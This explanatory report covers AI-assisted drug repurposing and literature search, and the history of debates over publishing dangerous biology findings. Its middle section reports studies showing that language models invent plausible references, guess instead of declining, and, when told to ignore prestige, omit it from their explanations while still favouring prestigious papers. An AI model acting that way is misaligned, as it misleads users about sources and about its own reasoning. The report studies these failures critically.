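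The man began to improve within three days of his first infusion. His abnormal blood results and organ problems resolved within 60 days. When the letter appeared in February 2025, he had been in remission for 22 months, his longest since diagnosis.

Coincidence is less likely because he had relapsed five times on other treatments and then stayed well for nearly two years. But he kept taking a BTK inhibitor and other drugs that act on the immune system, so adalimumab may work only in combination with them, and nobody knows how he would have done without adalimumab. One success can also happen when the success rate is very low. If ten doctors each try a different drug on a dying patient, and each drug has only a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one recovery is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. People will read about that recovery and not about the failures. The case is still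 a strong argument for testing TNF inhibitors in more patients, as Mumau and colleagues propose.

### Baricitinib for COVID-19

Baricitinib has had that kind of testing. In January 2020, scientists at the London company BenevolentAI began searching a knowledge graph for an approved drug that might treat the new coronavirus. According to *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib*, the graph combined dozens of structured databases with facts that software had extracted from the biomedical literature.

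The scientists wanted a drug that would both hinder the virus from entering cells and calm the dangerous immune overreaction that follows. They searched in rounds instead of simply taking the top entry on a list. *Expert-Augmented Computational Drug Repurposing Identified Baricitinib as a Treatment for COVID-19* describes how they examined part of the graph, added what they knew and searched again, often within hours.

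The final choice depended on ordinary pharmacology. Two cancer drugs, sunitinib and erlotinib, might have blocked the virus from entering cells, but patients would have struggled to tolerate the doses needed. According to *Knowledge Graphs for COVID-19*, baricitinib, fedratinib and ruxolitinib combined antiviral and anti-inflammatory properties. Baricitinib seemed best because patients take it by mouth once a day and its side effects are acceptable.

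In July 2020, the evidence for baricitinib as a COVID-19 treatment was not much stronger than the evidence is now for adalimumab in Castleman disease. *Can artificial intelligence identify effective COVID‐19 therapies?* (Schultz, Vera and Sinclair, 2020) discusses an experiment on infected liver organoids (tiny pieces of tissue grown in a laboratory) and four patients who improved while taking the drug. Many COVID-19 treatments that looked promising at that stage later failed.

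Three large randomised trials followed. Kalil and colleagues (2021) ran ACTT-2, in which everyone received the antiviral drug remdesivir and half also received baricitinib. The median time to recovery was seven days with baricitinib and eight without it. Marconi and colleagues (2021) ran COV-BARRIER, which added baricitinib to standard care. The trial narrowly missed its main goal, a reduction in the share of patients who died or needed more help with breathing, but fewer patients died in the baricitinib group. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2022) then ran a much larger trial in Britain.

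| Trial | Patients | Deaths within 28 days, with baricitinib | Deaths within 28 days, without | Relative death rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTT-2 | 1,033 | 5.1% | 7.8% | 0.65 (0.39–1.09) |
| COV-BARRIER | 1,525 | 8% | 13% | 0.57 (0.41–0.78) |
| RECOVERY | 8,156 | 12% | 14% | 0.87 (0.77–0.99) |

A relative rate below 1 favours baricitinib. The ACTT-2 interval includes 1, so its result could be due to chance. A 2021 review, *Current Status of Baricitinib as a Repurposed Therapy for COVID-19*, supported the drug only in combination with remdesivir. The benefit in RECOVERY was real but smaller than in COV-BARRIER, with about one death prevented for every 80 patients treated. When the RECOVERY group pooled nine trials of baricitinib and related drugs, the death rate was 20 per cent lower with treatment. The FDA approved baricitinib for certain patients hospitalised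 with COVID-19 in May 2022.

These trials show that baricitinib works, but not that BenevolentAI was right about why. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* reports that laboratory studies confirmed the drug inhibits the enzymes thought to help the virus enter cells. But dexamethasone and tocilizumab also reduce deaths from severe COVID-19 by calming the immune system, so baricitinib's benefit may come entirely from the anti-inflammatory effect that rheumatologists already knew about.

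Other researchers tested tofacitinib, a closely related arthritis drug, for Covid-19, so someone might have identified baricitinib as a treatment without a knowledge graph. BenevolentAI's search still gave baricitinib an early start, which mattered a lot in 2020.

### Google's AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

Google's AI co-scientist uses several language-model agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses (Gottweis et al., 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*). Its best-known result concerns bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

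José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London wanted to know why certain small pieces of parasitic DNA appear in many species of bacteria. These pieces carry the genes for their own protein shells, but they need a bacteriophage's tail to get into a new cell, and each phage usually infects only a narrow range of bacteria. In experiments they had not yet published, the team had found that the shells can pick up tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species.

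The team gave the co-scientist the question and some background. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched the unpublished result. The BBC ran a headline saying that AI had solved in two days a problem that took scientists years.

Much of the answer was already in print, though. In 2023 members of the same team had published a paper reporting that these pieces of DNA spread by stealing phage tails. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in 2025 that the team had given the system this paper. When it was published, the researchers thought the shells took tails only from phages in the same cell. They later learned that the shells could also pick up loose tails outside it. The remaining step was to drop the same-cell restriction. Penadés told Le Page that everything had been published, but in different bits, and that the system had put them together.

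That is a fair description of undiscovered public knowledge, and the hypothesis was correct, so the result deserves some credit. The comparison of two days with several years is unfair, because the scientists spent much of their time on experiments, including the ones behind the paper that the system read. They also chose a question they already knew had a good answer, whereas a laboratory would normally use such a tool on questions it hasn't answered. To judge the tool's value, a laboratory would need to know how often the first-ranked hypothesis is wrong.

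Google also reported that the co-scientist had suggested drugs for liver fibrosis. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that all of them were already well established as antifibrotic.

### Folinic acid for autism

Folinic acid, also called leucovorin, is a form of vitamin B9 that doctors have used for decades to reduce the toxic effects of some cancer drugs. Its proposed use in autism rests on a chain of findings that would suit a knowledge graph. Some autistic children have antibodies that block the usual route folate takes into the brain. A shortage of folate in the brain can impair speech, and folinic acid can get in by a different route.

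In July 2025 Every Cure was presenting this on its website as a "promising drug repurposing opportunity". It listed four randomised trials, from the United States, France, India and China, all with favourable results. It blamed limited awareness for the low use of the drug and the antibody test, and suggested that everyone with autism could consider being tested. By its account, then, this was a neglected finding in the plainest sense. (The idea had champions long before the AI platform existed, so it is not clear how much the platform contributed.)

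The four trials were small. The American one had 48 children and the French one had 19. In the Chinese trial, *Safety and Efficacy of High-Dose Folinic Acid in Children with Autism*, researchers assigned 50 children to folinic acid and 30 to a control group. Both groups improved on most measures over 12 weeks, and the treated children improved more in social reciprocity. The Indian trial recruited 80 children, more than a third of the total across the four trials. The *European Journal of Pediatrics* retracted the paper at the end of January 2026 over concerns about its data and statistical analysis.

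Goldman and Chabner (2026), in *Cerebral Folate Deficiency, Autism, and the Role of Leucovorin*, found no substantive evidence that a shortage of folate in the brain helps cause autism. They point out that a child can have the antibodies without low folate in the fluid around the brain. A graph could contain every step in the chain, each with a real citation, and still not show this problem unless it also recorded how often one step leads to the next.

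At a White House press conference on 22 September 2025, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a label change that would make leucovorin available to children with autism and predicted that "hundreds of thousands of kids" would benefit. The scientific basis was much narrower. López Lloreda (2025), in *The 23 studies the FDA based its expanded leucovorin label on*, obtained the list of publications behind the decision, which together covered 46 people, all with a rare genetic form of cerebral folate deficiency.

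On 10 March 2026 the FDA approved leucovorin only for a genetic disorder that affects about one person in a million, or around 70 children in the United States, according to FactCheck.org's *No Broad Autism Approval for Leucovorin, Despite FDA Commissioner’s Prior Suggestions* (2026). Aboulenein and Steenhuysen report in *US FDA approves leucovorin for ultra-rare genetic disorder causing autism-like symptoms* (2026) that the agency left out autism because it lacked data. In *Use of Leucovorin in Autistic Pediatric Patients*, the American Academy of Pediatrics advises against routine use in autistic children, although it accepts that some early studies suggest a benefit in carefully selected cases.

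By then many families had already sought the drug. New outpatient prescriptions for children aged five and over rose by 71 per cent in the first couple of months after the press conference, according to a *Lancet* study cited by FactCheck.org. AAHMS's *Leucovorin & Autism* (2026) also describes confusion about what the drug is for. Nobody has ruled out that folinic acid helps some autistic children, and a large trial might yet find a group that benefits. For now the treatment is unproven, and it became popular before anyone had tested it properly.

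Every Cure changed its position too. Its page *Calcium Folinate may help with improving verbal communication in certain individuals*, last updated in March 2026, now focuses on the vitamin deficiency rather than autism, marks the Indian trial as retracted and no longer suggests that every autistic person consider a test. Folinic acid is no longer one of Every Cure's active programs. But the page still counts the retracted trial among four successes and gives the same response rates as before, 44 to 56 per cent with the drug and 14 to 20 per cent with a placebo.

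### Overlooked warnings

Literature mining can also find reasons not to give someone a drug. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. She inhaled hexamethonium, an old blood-pressure drug, and died of lung damage about a month later. In *Johns Hopkins' Tragedy* (2001), the librarian Eva Perkins describes how the lead researcher had looked for reports of harm in a few sources, including PubMed, which then went back only to 1966. Papers from the 1950s had linked hexamethonium to lung damage, and later publications cited them.

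The warning was already in print, and a search that covered older papers or followed citations backwards could have found it without anyone generating a hypothesis. A research agent can do both at little expense before every trial, if the old journals have been digitised. The search may produce only a list of alarming papers for a pharmacologist to read, but such a list is far easier to act on than a list of possible cures, because a researcher who finds a credible report of lung damage can postpone the study while someone investigates.

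Software can also find harms that no single report reveals. Tatonetti and colleagues (2011), in *Detecting Drug Interactions From Adverse-Event Reports*, searched the FDA's database of suspected side effects for patterns typical of drugs that disturb blood sugar. The search pointed to a combination of two common drugs, the antidepressant paroxetine and the cholesterol drug pravastatin. The team then checked hospital records and found that blood sugar rose by an average of 48 milligrams per decilitre in people with diabetes after they started taking both. Neither drug had a similar effect alone. The finding did not come from a randomised trial, but doctors can respond to it by monitoring blood sugar or choosing a different antidepressant.

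A warning generally needs less proof than a treatment because checking it usually does less harm than ignoring it. But a false alarm can put patients off a useful drug. President Trump and others created this risk when they publicised an unproven link between autism and the use of paracetamol (Tylenol) in pregnancy, at the same press conference that promoted leucovorin.

### Trials, money and unreliable papers

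A program can score tens of millions of pairs in a day, but testing a result still requires enough patients for a trial. The three baricitinib trials could enroll more than 10,000 people because so many patients were in hospital. Recruitment is harder for rare diseases. *A Placebo-Controlled Exploratory Trial of Sirolimus for Tocilizumab-Resistant Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Koga, Sumiyoshi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from just two patients in a trial that ended early. Fajgenbaum estimates that a few thousand people worldwide have a deadly flare-up of the disease each year, so a trial of adalimumab would probably need hospitals in many countries.

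Regulators can accept weaker evidence when a trial is impossible. The FDA based its leucovorin approval on published case reports and an understanding of how the drug works. This gave the few dozen children with the genetic condition an approved treatment without a new trial. Mazer-Amirshahi, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *ACMT Position Statement*, object that the agency bypassed its usual standard for a condition that overlaps with a much more common diagnosis. Their concern is reasonable, given what happened to prescriptions, but always requiring a randomised trial would leave some very rare diseases without any approved drug.

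Even where there are enough patients for a study, someone has to pay for it. Every Cure estimates that 80 per cent of FDA-approved drugs are off-patent and unprofitable, so companies have little reason to fund studies of new uses for them. Baricitinib was still under patent, and its manufacturer, Eli Lilly, sponsored the COV-BARRIER trial. Leucovorin had no such sponsor. GSK no longer makes the brand-name version, but the FDA had to work with the company to change the label because GSK holds the original approval.

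The local anaesthetic lidocaine, the subject of two of Every Cure's nine programs, has the same problem. Badwe and colleagues (2023) reported a randomised trial in India with about 1,600 women having surgery for early breast cancer. Five-year survival was 90.1 per cent among those who had lidocaine injected around the tumour before surgery, and 86.4 per cent among those who did not. If a second trial confirmed this, surgeons could adopt a very cheap treatment almost anywhere, but no manufacturer stands to earn much from running that trial.

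Public and charitable money fills part of the gap. Every Cure has a $48.3 million contract from ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, and a $60 million philanthropic commitment for laboratory and clinical studies. It hopes to advance treatments for 15 to 25 diseases by 2030. If the treatments work, that would be excellent value, since Every Cure estimates that developing one new drug costs about $1 billion.

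Better software will not correct bias or errors in the papers it reads. Doctors are more likely to write up a surprising recovery than another failure, so a graph built partly from case reports will contain too many successes. A program that counted trials of folinic acid in the summer of 2025 would have found four favourable ones, including the Indian trial that was later retracted. Developers can and should remove retracted papers automatically, but that would not have helped at the time, because the journal did not retract the trial until more than a year after publication.

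## Do AI systems correct the neglect or repeat it?

AI systems both correct the neglect and repeat it. A language model that suggests references from memory strongly favours famous papers, while a research agent that searches also finds papers nobody has cited. But agents still miss much of the relevant literature, often because they can't open it. When different models choose from the same list of papers, they also tend to pick the same ones.

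### References from memory

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) tested which references GPT-4 suggests without searching. They gave it the start of 166 machine-learning papers that came out after its training data ended, without the reference lists, and asked which works were being cited. About 64 per cent of its suggestions were real publications. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works actually cited, and differences in age, venue and title length did not explain the gap. When the team told GPT-4 which references did not exist and asked for replacements, the share of real ones rose to about 87 per cent, but the new references had nearly the same profile.

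In a larger study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the abstracts and basic details of 10,000 papers from the sciences and humanities. The model proposed about 275,000 references, of which 43 per cent matched a real publication. About 90 per cent of the matches were among the most cited 10 per cent of papers in their field and year. More than 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, over twice the share among the references in the original papers.

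This bias follows from how models learn. A paper with 5,000 citations appears in 5,000 reference lists, and each list in the training text makes the model a little more likely to produce the paper's title in the right context. An uncited paper appears in none, and if the model saw the paper itself once, later training can undo the little it learned. The model still learns what titles and author names in the field usually look like, which is enough to invent a plausible reference. In the study of 166 papers, the works that GPT-4 replaced with invented ones tended to be the least cited.

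When a model cannot answer a question correctly, it can guess or decline to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates exclude the questions a model gets right, so a model that answered 70 per cent of questions correctly and guessed on 59 per cent of the rest would give a wrong answer to about 18 per cent of all questions. The share of questions a model cannot answer is probably much larger for neglected work, so a high guessing rate does the most damage there.

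AI agents that search for papers now rarely invent them. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a test in which seven agents looked for pre-2005 experiments on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Five invented no references, but even the best agent missed about half of the 19 papers that experts had relied on.

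### What search changes

Search by meaning ranks papers by their text alone, so it has no built-in preference for famous papers. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) reports that adding citation counts or publication dates to such a ranking generally made it worse at finding the works cited in review articles. Some tools use citation counts anyway, including RefAI and Pathfinder, an astronomy tool in the survey by Adamidi and colleagues. Pathfinder also takes a paper's age into account.

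Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, shows both tendencies. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked it ten questions about research on science itself. Its reports cited 262 works, of which 56 had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. Asta therefore does surface uncited papers, although some of them were probably just new. When they asked the same questions a few days later, between 34 and 96 per cent of the original references reappeared, depending on the question, so a user who runs a search only once can miss a paper by chance.

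Some evidence also suggests that AI search has broadened what scientists read. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used records of 246 million views and downloads from arXiv, a preprint archive. They compared visitors arriving from Bing with those arriving from Google, before and after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened books at a 26 per cent higher rate than the comparison with Google would predict, and they opened papers that were slightly newer and less cited. Authors who had started to write with language models also cited slightly less famous work, by about 2 per cent on average.

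These effects favour less famous work, but they are small, and the study could not show that AI caused them. The data also end in mid-2024, before research agents were available. The shift was towards newer papers, so it would not help researchers find a forgotten result from 1961.

When AI models chose citations themselves, they corrected one human bias but strengthened another. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, hid citations in 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular and older papers more than the human authors had, but they also cited more work from outside the authors' social circle. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) similarly finds that people cite their direct collaborators 2.5 times as often as the best AI ranking systems do.

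That study also describes an agent that reads a whole paper, then follows its references and the references in those papers. The agent found roughly ten times the share of relevant papers that a keyword search did. This technique should work well for a paper that a few people cited long ago, but it cannot find one that nobody has cited.

### How models choose between papers

Finding a neglected paper doesn't help if the model leaves it out of its answer. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, tested whether prestige affects which papers models recommend. They gave eight models 250 questions in computer science, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. Then they swapped the authors' records, journals and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers while keeping every title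 and abstract the same. The models changed 39 per cent of their recommendations. The three most capable models changed between 22 and 27 per cent.

Those percentages probably overstate the bias. The models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question, and only 41 per cent of the changes went to a paper with more apparent prestige. Better evidence of bias is that the prestigious papers received 52 per cent of recommendations with their own details but 32.5 per cent with somebody else's. But giving a middling paper false prestige hardly helped it, and two of the three most capable models chose such papers slightly less often than chance.

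Telling a model to ignore prestige does not work reliably. A mild instruction made the three most capable models change their picks slightly more often, while a forceful one reduced changes across all eight models from 44 to 31 per cent. Both instructions made the models mention prestige far less in their explanations, so anyone reading only the explanations would think the problem had nearly gone. Removing names, journals and citation counts from the list before asking is safer.

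AI models share a preference for some papers even without citation counts or real author names and dates. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers from a pool of 120 on one machine-learning topic, with real titles and abstracts but false authors and dates. Each model could cite at most ten papers from a set. The twelve papers each model cited most received 23 to 30 per cent of its citations, compared with 15.6 per cent if it had chosen at random. Each model never cited between two and 20 of the papers, although every paper appeared in about 30 sets. If a model picked ten papers at random from each set, the probability of a given paper going uncited 30 times in a row would be (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000.

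Models from different companies shared most of these preferences, and even the best mixture of models left 55 per cent of the excess concentration. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than it seems. Eight human experts who did part of the same task didn't show this pattern, but one of them did most of the work, and choices that look random could reflect haste as well as open-mindedness. The models might also agree because some of the abstracts are better. The experiment does show that a paper with an unappealing abstract can lose out with every major model at once.

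The models showed measurable favouritism only when they were limited to ten citations. Without that limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers. Someone looking for neglected work should therefore ask for all relevant papers rather than the ten best.

### Does AI narrow science?

People often cite *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, as evidence that AI makes science narrower. The team examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to identify about 311,000 of them as using AI. They converted papers into embeddings and measured the spread of a sample by the distance from its centre to its furthest member. Papers that used AI had a 4.63 per cent smaller spread than papers that did not.

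The study has little direct bearing on literature search. It counts papers that used AI as a research method, for example to classify images or predict molecular properties, and most of the period it covers predates large language models. A biologist who used a chatbot to find a forgotten paper and then ran an ordinary experiment would not count as an AI user. The 4.63 per cent figure is a difference between two groups of papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount.

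Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, which suggests that a tool that supplies missing data could draw research into areas where data had been scarce. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found a similar effect with AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They saw no such shift in early drug development.

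### What the agents could not open

How much an agent finds depends heavily on what it can open. In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues asked five AI tools to find as many as possible of the 102 articles known to contain the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe (*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, 2026). The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57.

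The researchers then let two of the tools search through a university library's subscriptions. OpenAI's Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Anthropic's Claude Code from 15 to 79. The test covered one topic, with one run per tool, but gains this large are unlikely to be chance. Paywalls were not the only barrier that the tools met:

- **Blocked robots.** The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website refused Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The site admitted Codex, which found eight.
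- **Scanned pages.** The publisher of the magazine *Weather* offers many articles from before about 2005 only as images, so a search cannot match words inside them. The tools found two of the 11 *Weather* articles from that period and seven of the 11 from other journals.
- **Shallow indexes.** Web of Science searches titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase. Google Scholar searches the full text and returned 183.

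A search limited to abstracts can't find a buried remark like Pommerenke's, which no abstract mentions. Asta searches the abstracts of about 108 million papers but the full text of only about 12 million, all open access. For roughly eight papers in nine, it can find only what the abstract contains. In the search for heart-muscle experiments, 37 per cent of the real papers that the agents cited were closed or behind a paywall, so the agents may not have been able to read the results.

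Searches can also miss findings in figures and tables. Many indexes contain only running text, and software that extracts a table from a PDF can separate a number from its column heading. A value shown only as a point on a graph is not in the text. Current models can read an image of a page quite well, but only if the search finds that page first.

These barriers affect old work most. Without the controlled login, the five tools together found 78 per cent of the Spanish-plume articles from 2020 onwards and 48 per cent of those from 1995 to 2019. Library access removed the age gap for Codex, but Claude Code still found only 39 per cent of the articles from before 2000, compared with 93 per cent of the newest.

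Access does not explain every miss. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tested whether agents could find the papers that had inspired new research projects. About half of these papers never appeared in an agent's search results, and the agents dropped many that did. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best agent found 21 per cent of the papers that experts had cited in their surveys, and newer agents reached 25 per cent in a later test. In *SciNet* (2026), the best systems found less than 2 per cent of the most novel papers in a field when asked for them. Some of the missed papers in such tests may have been included because researchers like to cite their collaborators, but that could hardly account for gaps of this size.

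### Are neglected papers worse papers?

The simplest argument for leaving neglected papers alone is that scientists have already judged them. Citations are a crude filter, but they carry some information. A mistake in a paper is more likely to have gone unnoticed if nobody has built on its results.

Among well-known papers, though, citation counts are a poor guide to whether a finding is true. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) looked at studies from leading psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to repeat. The studies that failed to replicate had more citations than those that succeeded, and the gap did not change after the failures became public. Only 12 per cent of later citations mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they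 find interesting.

The comparison undermines the idea that a famous finding is the safer choice, but it cannot show that uncited papers are sound, because all of those studies had appeared in leading journals and attracted attention. An AI tool that follows the majority view will also repeat the majority's errors. In the Spanish-plume study, one AI-written review described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition describes warm, *dry* air above a moist layer.

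Little-cited papers carry a special risk when a machine searches them in bulk. Suppose 100 small studies test a treatment that does nothing. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about five will report a significant effect by chance. An agent that looks for overlooked evidence of an effect may return those five and none of the others. Even if it quoted each study accurately, it would give the false impression that the treatment works.

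The number of unread papers is also growing, and their quality is becoming harder to judge. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models then posted 36 to 60 per cent more preprints, depending on the archive. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with its help, so polished prose is no longer a sign of careful work.

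Retraction should catch the worst papers, but it depends on someone reading them closely enough to complain, and an obscure paper may have no retraction notice because nobody has. AI tools can also overlook existing notices. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini assess 217 papers that were retracted or in serious doubt, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and most of the papers received high marks.

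GPT-4o mini was a small model and is now several generations old. A research agent that opens the journal's page is much more likely to see the notice, but a copy on an author's website or a preprint server may not include it. An automatic check against a database of retractions would catch most such cases, but only after the journal has acted, as with the folinic acid trial.

### Checking a surfaced finding

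Someone who gets a promising old result from an AI system can do most of the necessary checking in an afternoon:

1. **Find the claim in the paper itself.** Ask the tool for an exact quotation and a page number. In the Spanish-plume study, every quotation that Codex and Claude Code entered in their databases was genuine, but Google's NotebookLM altered seven of its 101. In a separate review, it credited an article with a sentence that a referee had written about the manuscript.
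2. **See what the paper does with the claim.** The same tools classed between 40 and 79 per cent of passing mentions as substantial discussions. A sentence in an introduction may only repeat somebody else's result.
3. **Look for retractions, corrections and replies.** Check the journal's page for the paper, and do the same for any earlier study that the result depends on.
4. **Search for the opposite result.** Ask for failed replications and null findings with as much effort as went into finding the original.
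5. **Read the search log.** It may show which sites refused the agent. Log in through a library if possible, and search separately for older work, for scanned journals and in other languages.
6. **Repeat the search in different words.** A single run can miss papers that the next one finds. A second model adds less than a second database.
7. **Ask a specialist.** One of the AI-written reviews used the abbreviation for "convective inhibition" to mean "capping inversion". The sources were real and the sentence read well, so only somebody who knew the subject would have noticed.

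## What has biology and chemistry publishing learned about dangerous findings?

Some true findings are dangerous, so confirming that a finding is true does not settle whether to publicise it. Biologists have argued about this in public since 2001. In three of the four best-known cases, journals printed the papers in full. In the fourth, the researchers withheld a gene sequence, but other scientists released it 14 months later. The US government has since tried to make the decision earlier, when it funds an experiment, but this does not address papers already in print.

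### Mousepox

In 2001 Australian researchers working on a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered unexpectedly killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting fear that somebody might alter smallpox in a similar way and defeat the vaccine.

Two committees had reviewed the experiment beforehand, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*. The researchers had mentioned that the virus might be lethal but thought it unlikely. One of them, Ronald Jackson, recalled that neither committee raised any issue beyond routine containment.

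Jackson and his colleague Ian Ramshaw consulted other Australian scientists and two authorities on smallpox, Donald Henderson and Frank Fenner. The Australian government judged that publishing was safer than keeping quiet, mainly because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

Critics replied that information about altering smallpox could only endanger people. The government wanted to warn well-meaning scientists who might have an accident, while the critics wanted to keep the idea from someone planning an attack, but a published warning reaches both kinds of reader.

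Another team at the same institution thought that the result had been predictable and that nobody should therefore have tried the experiment. If earlier papers were enough to predict it, the dangerous conclusion was already undiscovered public knowledge. Suppressing the new paper would then have removed the confirmation, but the earlier papers that implied the result would still have been available.

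Some experts thought the paper had helped the security field because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. But FAS reports that the security concerns completely overshadowed the original project's scientific aims, and that CSIRO, the Australian research agency involved, stopped making its staff available for interviews.

### Two papers on bird flu

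The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Lewis and colleagues cite 860 confirmed human cases and 454 deaths since 2003. That is a death rate of 53 per cent, although they give it as 58 per cent. The true rate is probably lower, since doctors are less likely to test people with mild infections. The virus does not pass easily from person to person, which has limited the danger so far.

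In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result with a different experiment. The US government had funded both. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

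The editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, for an opinion. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against full publication in either journal. The board wanted the authors to remove the information needed to repeat the experiments. It judged that the likely benefits, such as better vaccines and better monitoring of wild birds, did not justify the risk of misuse. The Scientist reported that more than 20 members defended the decision in a joint comment.

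The board did not want total secrecy. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* reports that its chair said people with a legitimate need should still get the information. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* describes the plan, under which authorised researchers would have received every detail.

The redaction plan conflicted with a 1985 Reagan administration directive under which the results of fundamental research are either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that a redacted paper is neither, so redaction was not an option unless the government invoked export controls. Classification was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The Dutch government tried to apply export controls to Fouchier's work, an approach that Lewis and colleagues say critics have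 called inappropriate for biology.

Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, at first for 60 days, while governments and the World Health Organization held meetings. The journalist Branswell recalls that the board eventually reconsidered. Both papers appeared in 2012.

Lewis and colleagues consider the underlying argument largely unresolved. If laboratories know which changes help the virus spread, they can look for them in samples from birds and get an earlier warning of a natural pandemic. The same knowledge would make it easier for someone to start one deliberately. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as one of the "bad actors". On that view, withholding the findings also carries a risk, so neither publishing nor withholding is simply the cautious choice.

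### The missing botulinum sequence

In October 2013 Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported finding what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, in a sample from a sick baby. Existing antitoxins did not neutralise it in the team's tests, so after consulting several federal agencies they decided to withhold its genetic sequence. Editors at the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to this, as the public radio station KNKX (2014) reported, and made an exception to their rule that authors must deposit sequences in a public database.

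Fouchier, whose own paper had caused trouble two years earlier, thought the team could have waited for an antitoxin. "Why rush now?" he asked Branswell. The journal's deputy editor, David Hooper, answered that other scientists needed to know about the toxin. The journal planned to publish the sequence once an antitoxin existed.

In June 2015 a team from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin reported that an existing, licensed antitoxin completely blocked the new toxin in mice and in cell culture. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre that runs a news service, that the California researchers had used an older antitoxin that may have lost some strength, though she called this a guess. Federal scientists had already released the sequence in December 2014, after learning of the CDC's preliminary results.

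The secrecy probably delayed the correction. Lewis and colleagues argue that it severely restricted how many groups could work on countermeasures, and the excluded groups could also have checked the original claim. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the NSABB, noted that other researchers had to redo the sequencing from scratch. They could do this only because federally vetted laboratories had received samples of the bacterium. Keim thought the laboratories should have had them sooner.

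Keim still thought much of the process had worked. The authors had recognised the risk themselves, and the journal had found a way to publish the warning without the dangerous part. But he objected to withholding the sequence from everyone. Hospitals and banks share sensitive data every day, so he proposed that an independent third party could hold such information and pass it to qualified researchers, or that a "sunset clause" could force its release after a set time. Either would also stop a team from using security as an excuse to keep its rivals out.

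This is the only one of the four cases where the redacted information stayed secret for as long as anyone wanted. That was possible because the bacterium was rare and the law already controlled who could have it. When a paper contains only an idea, there is no physical sample to control.

### Horsepox

On 19 January 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper in which Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans described making a complete horsepox virus in the laboratory. Nobody had detected horsepox in the wild since the mid-1980s. Because horsepox is related to smallpox, critics asked why a journal would publish the method. Lewis and colleagues list the episode among the signs that existing safeguards sometimes fail.

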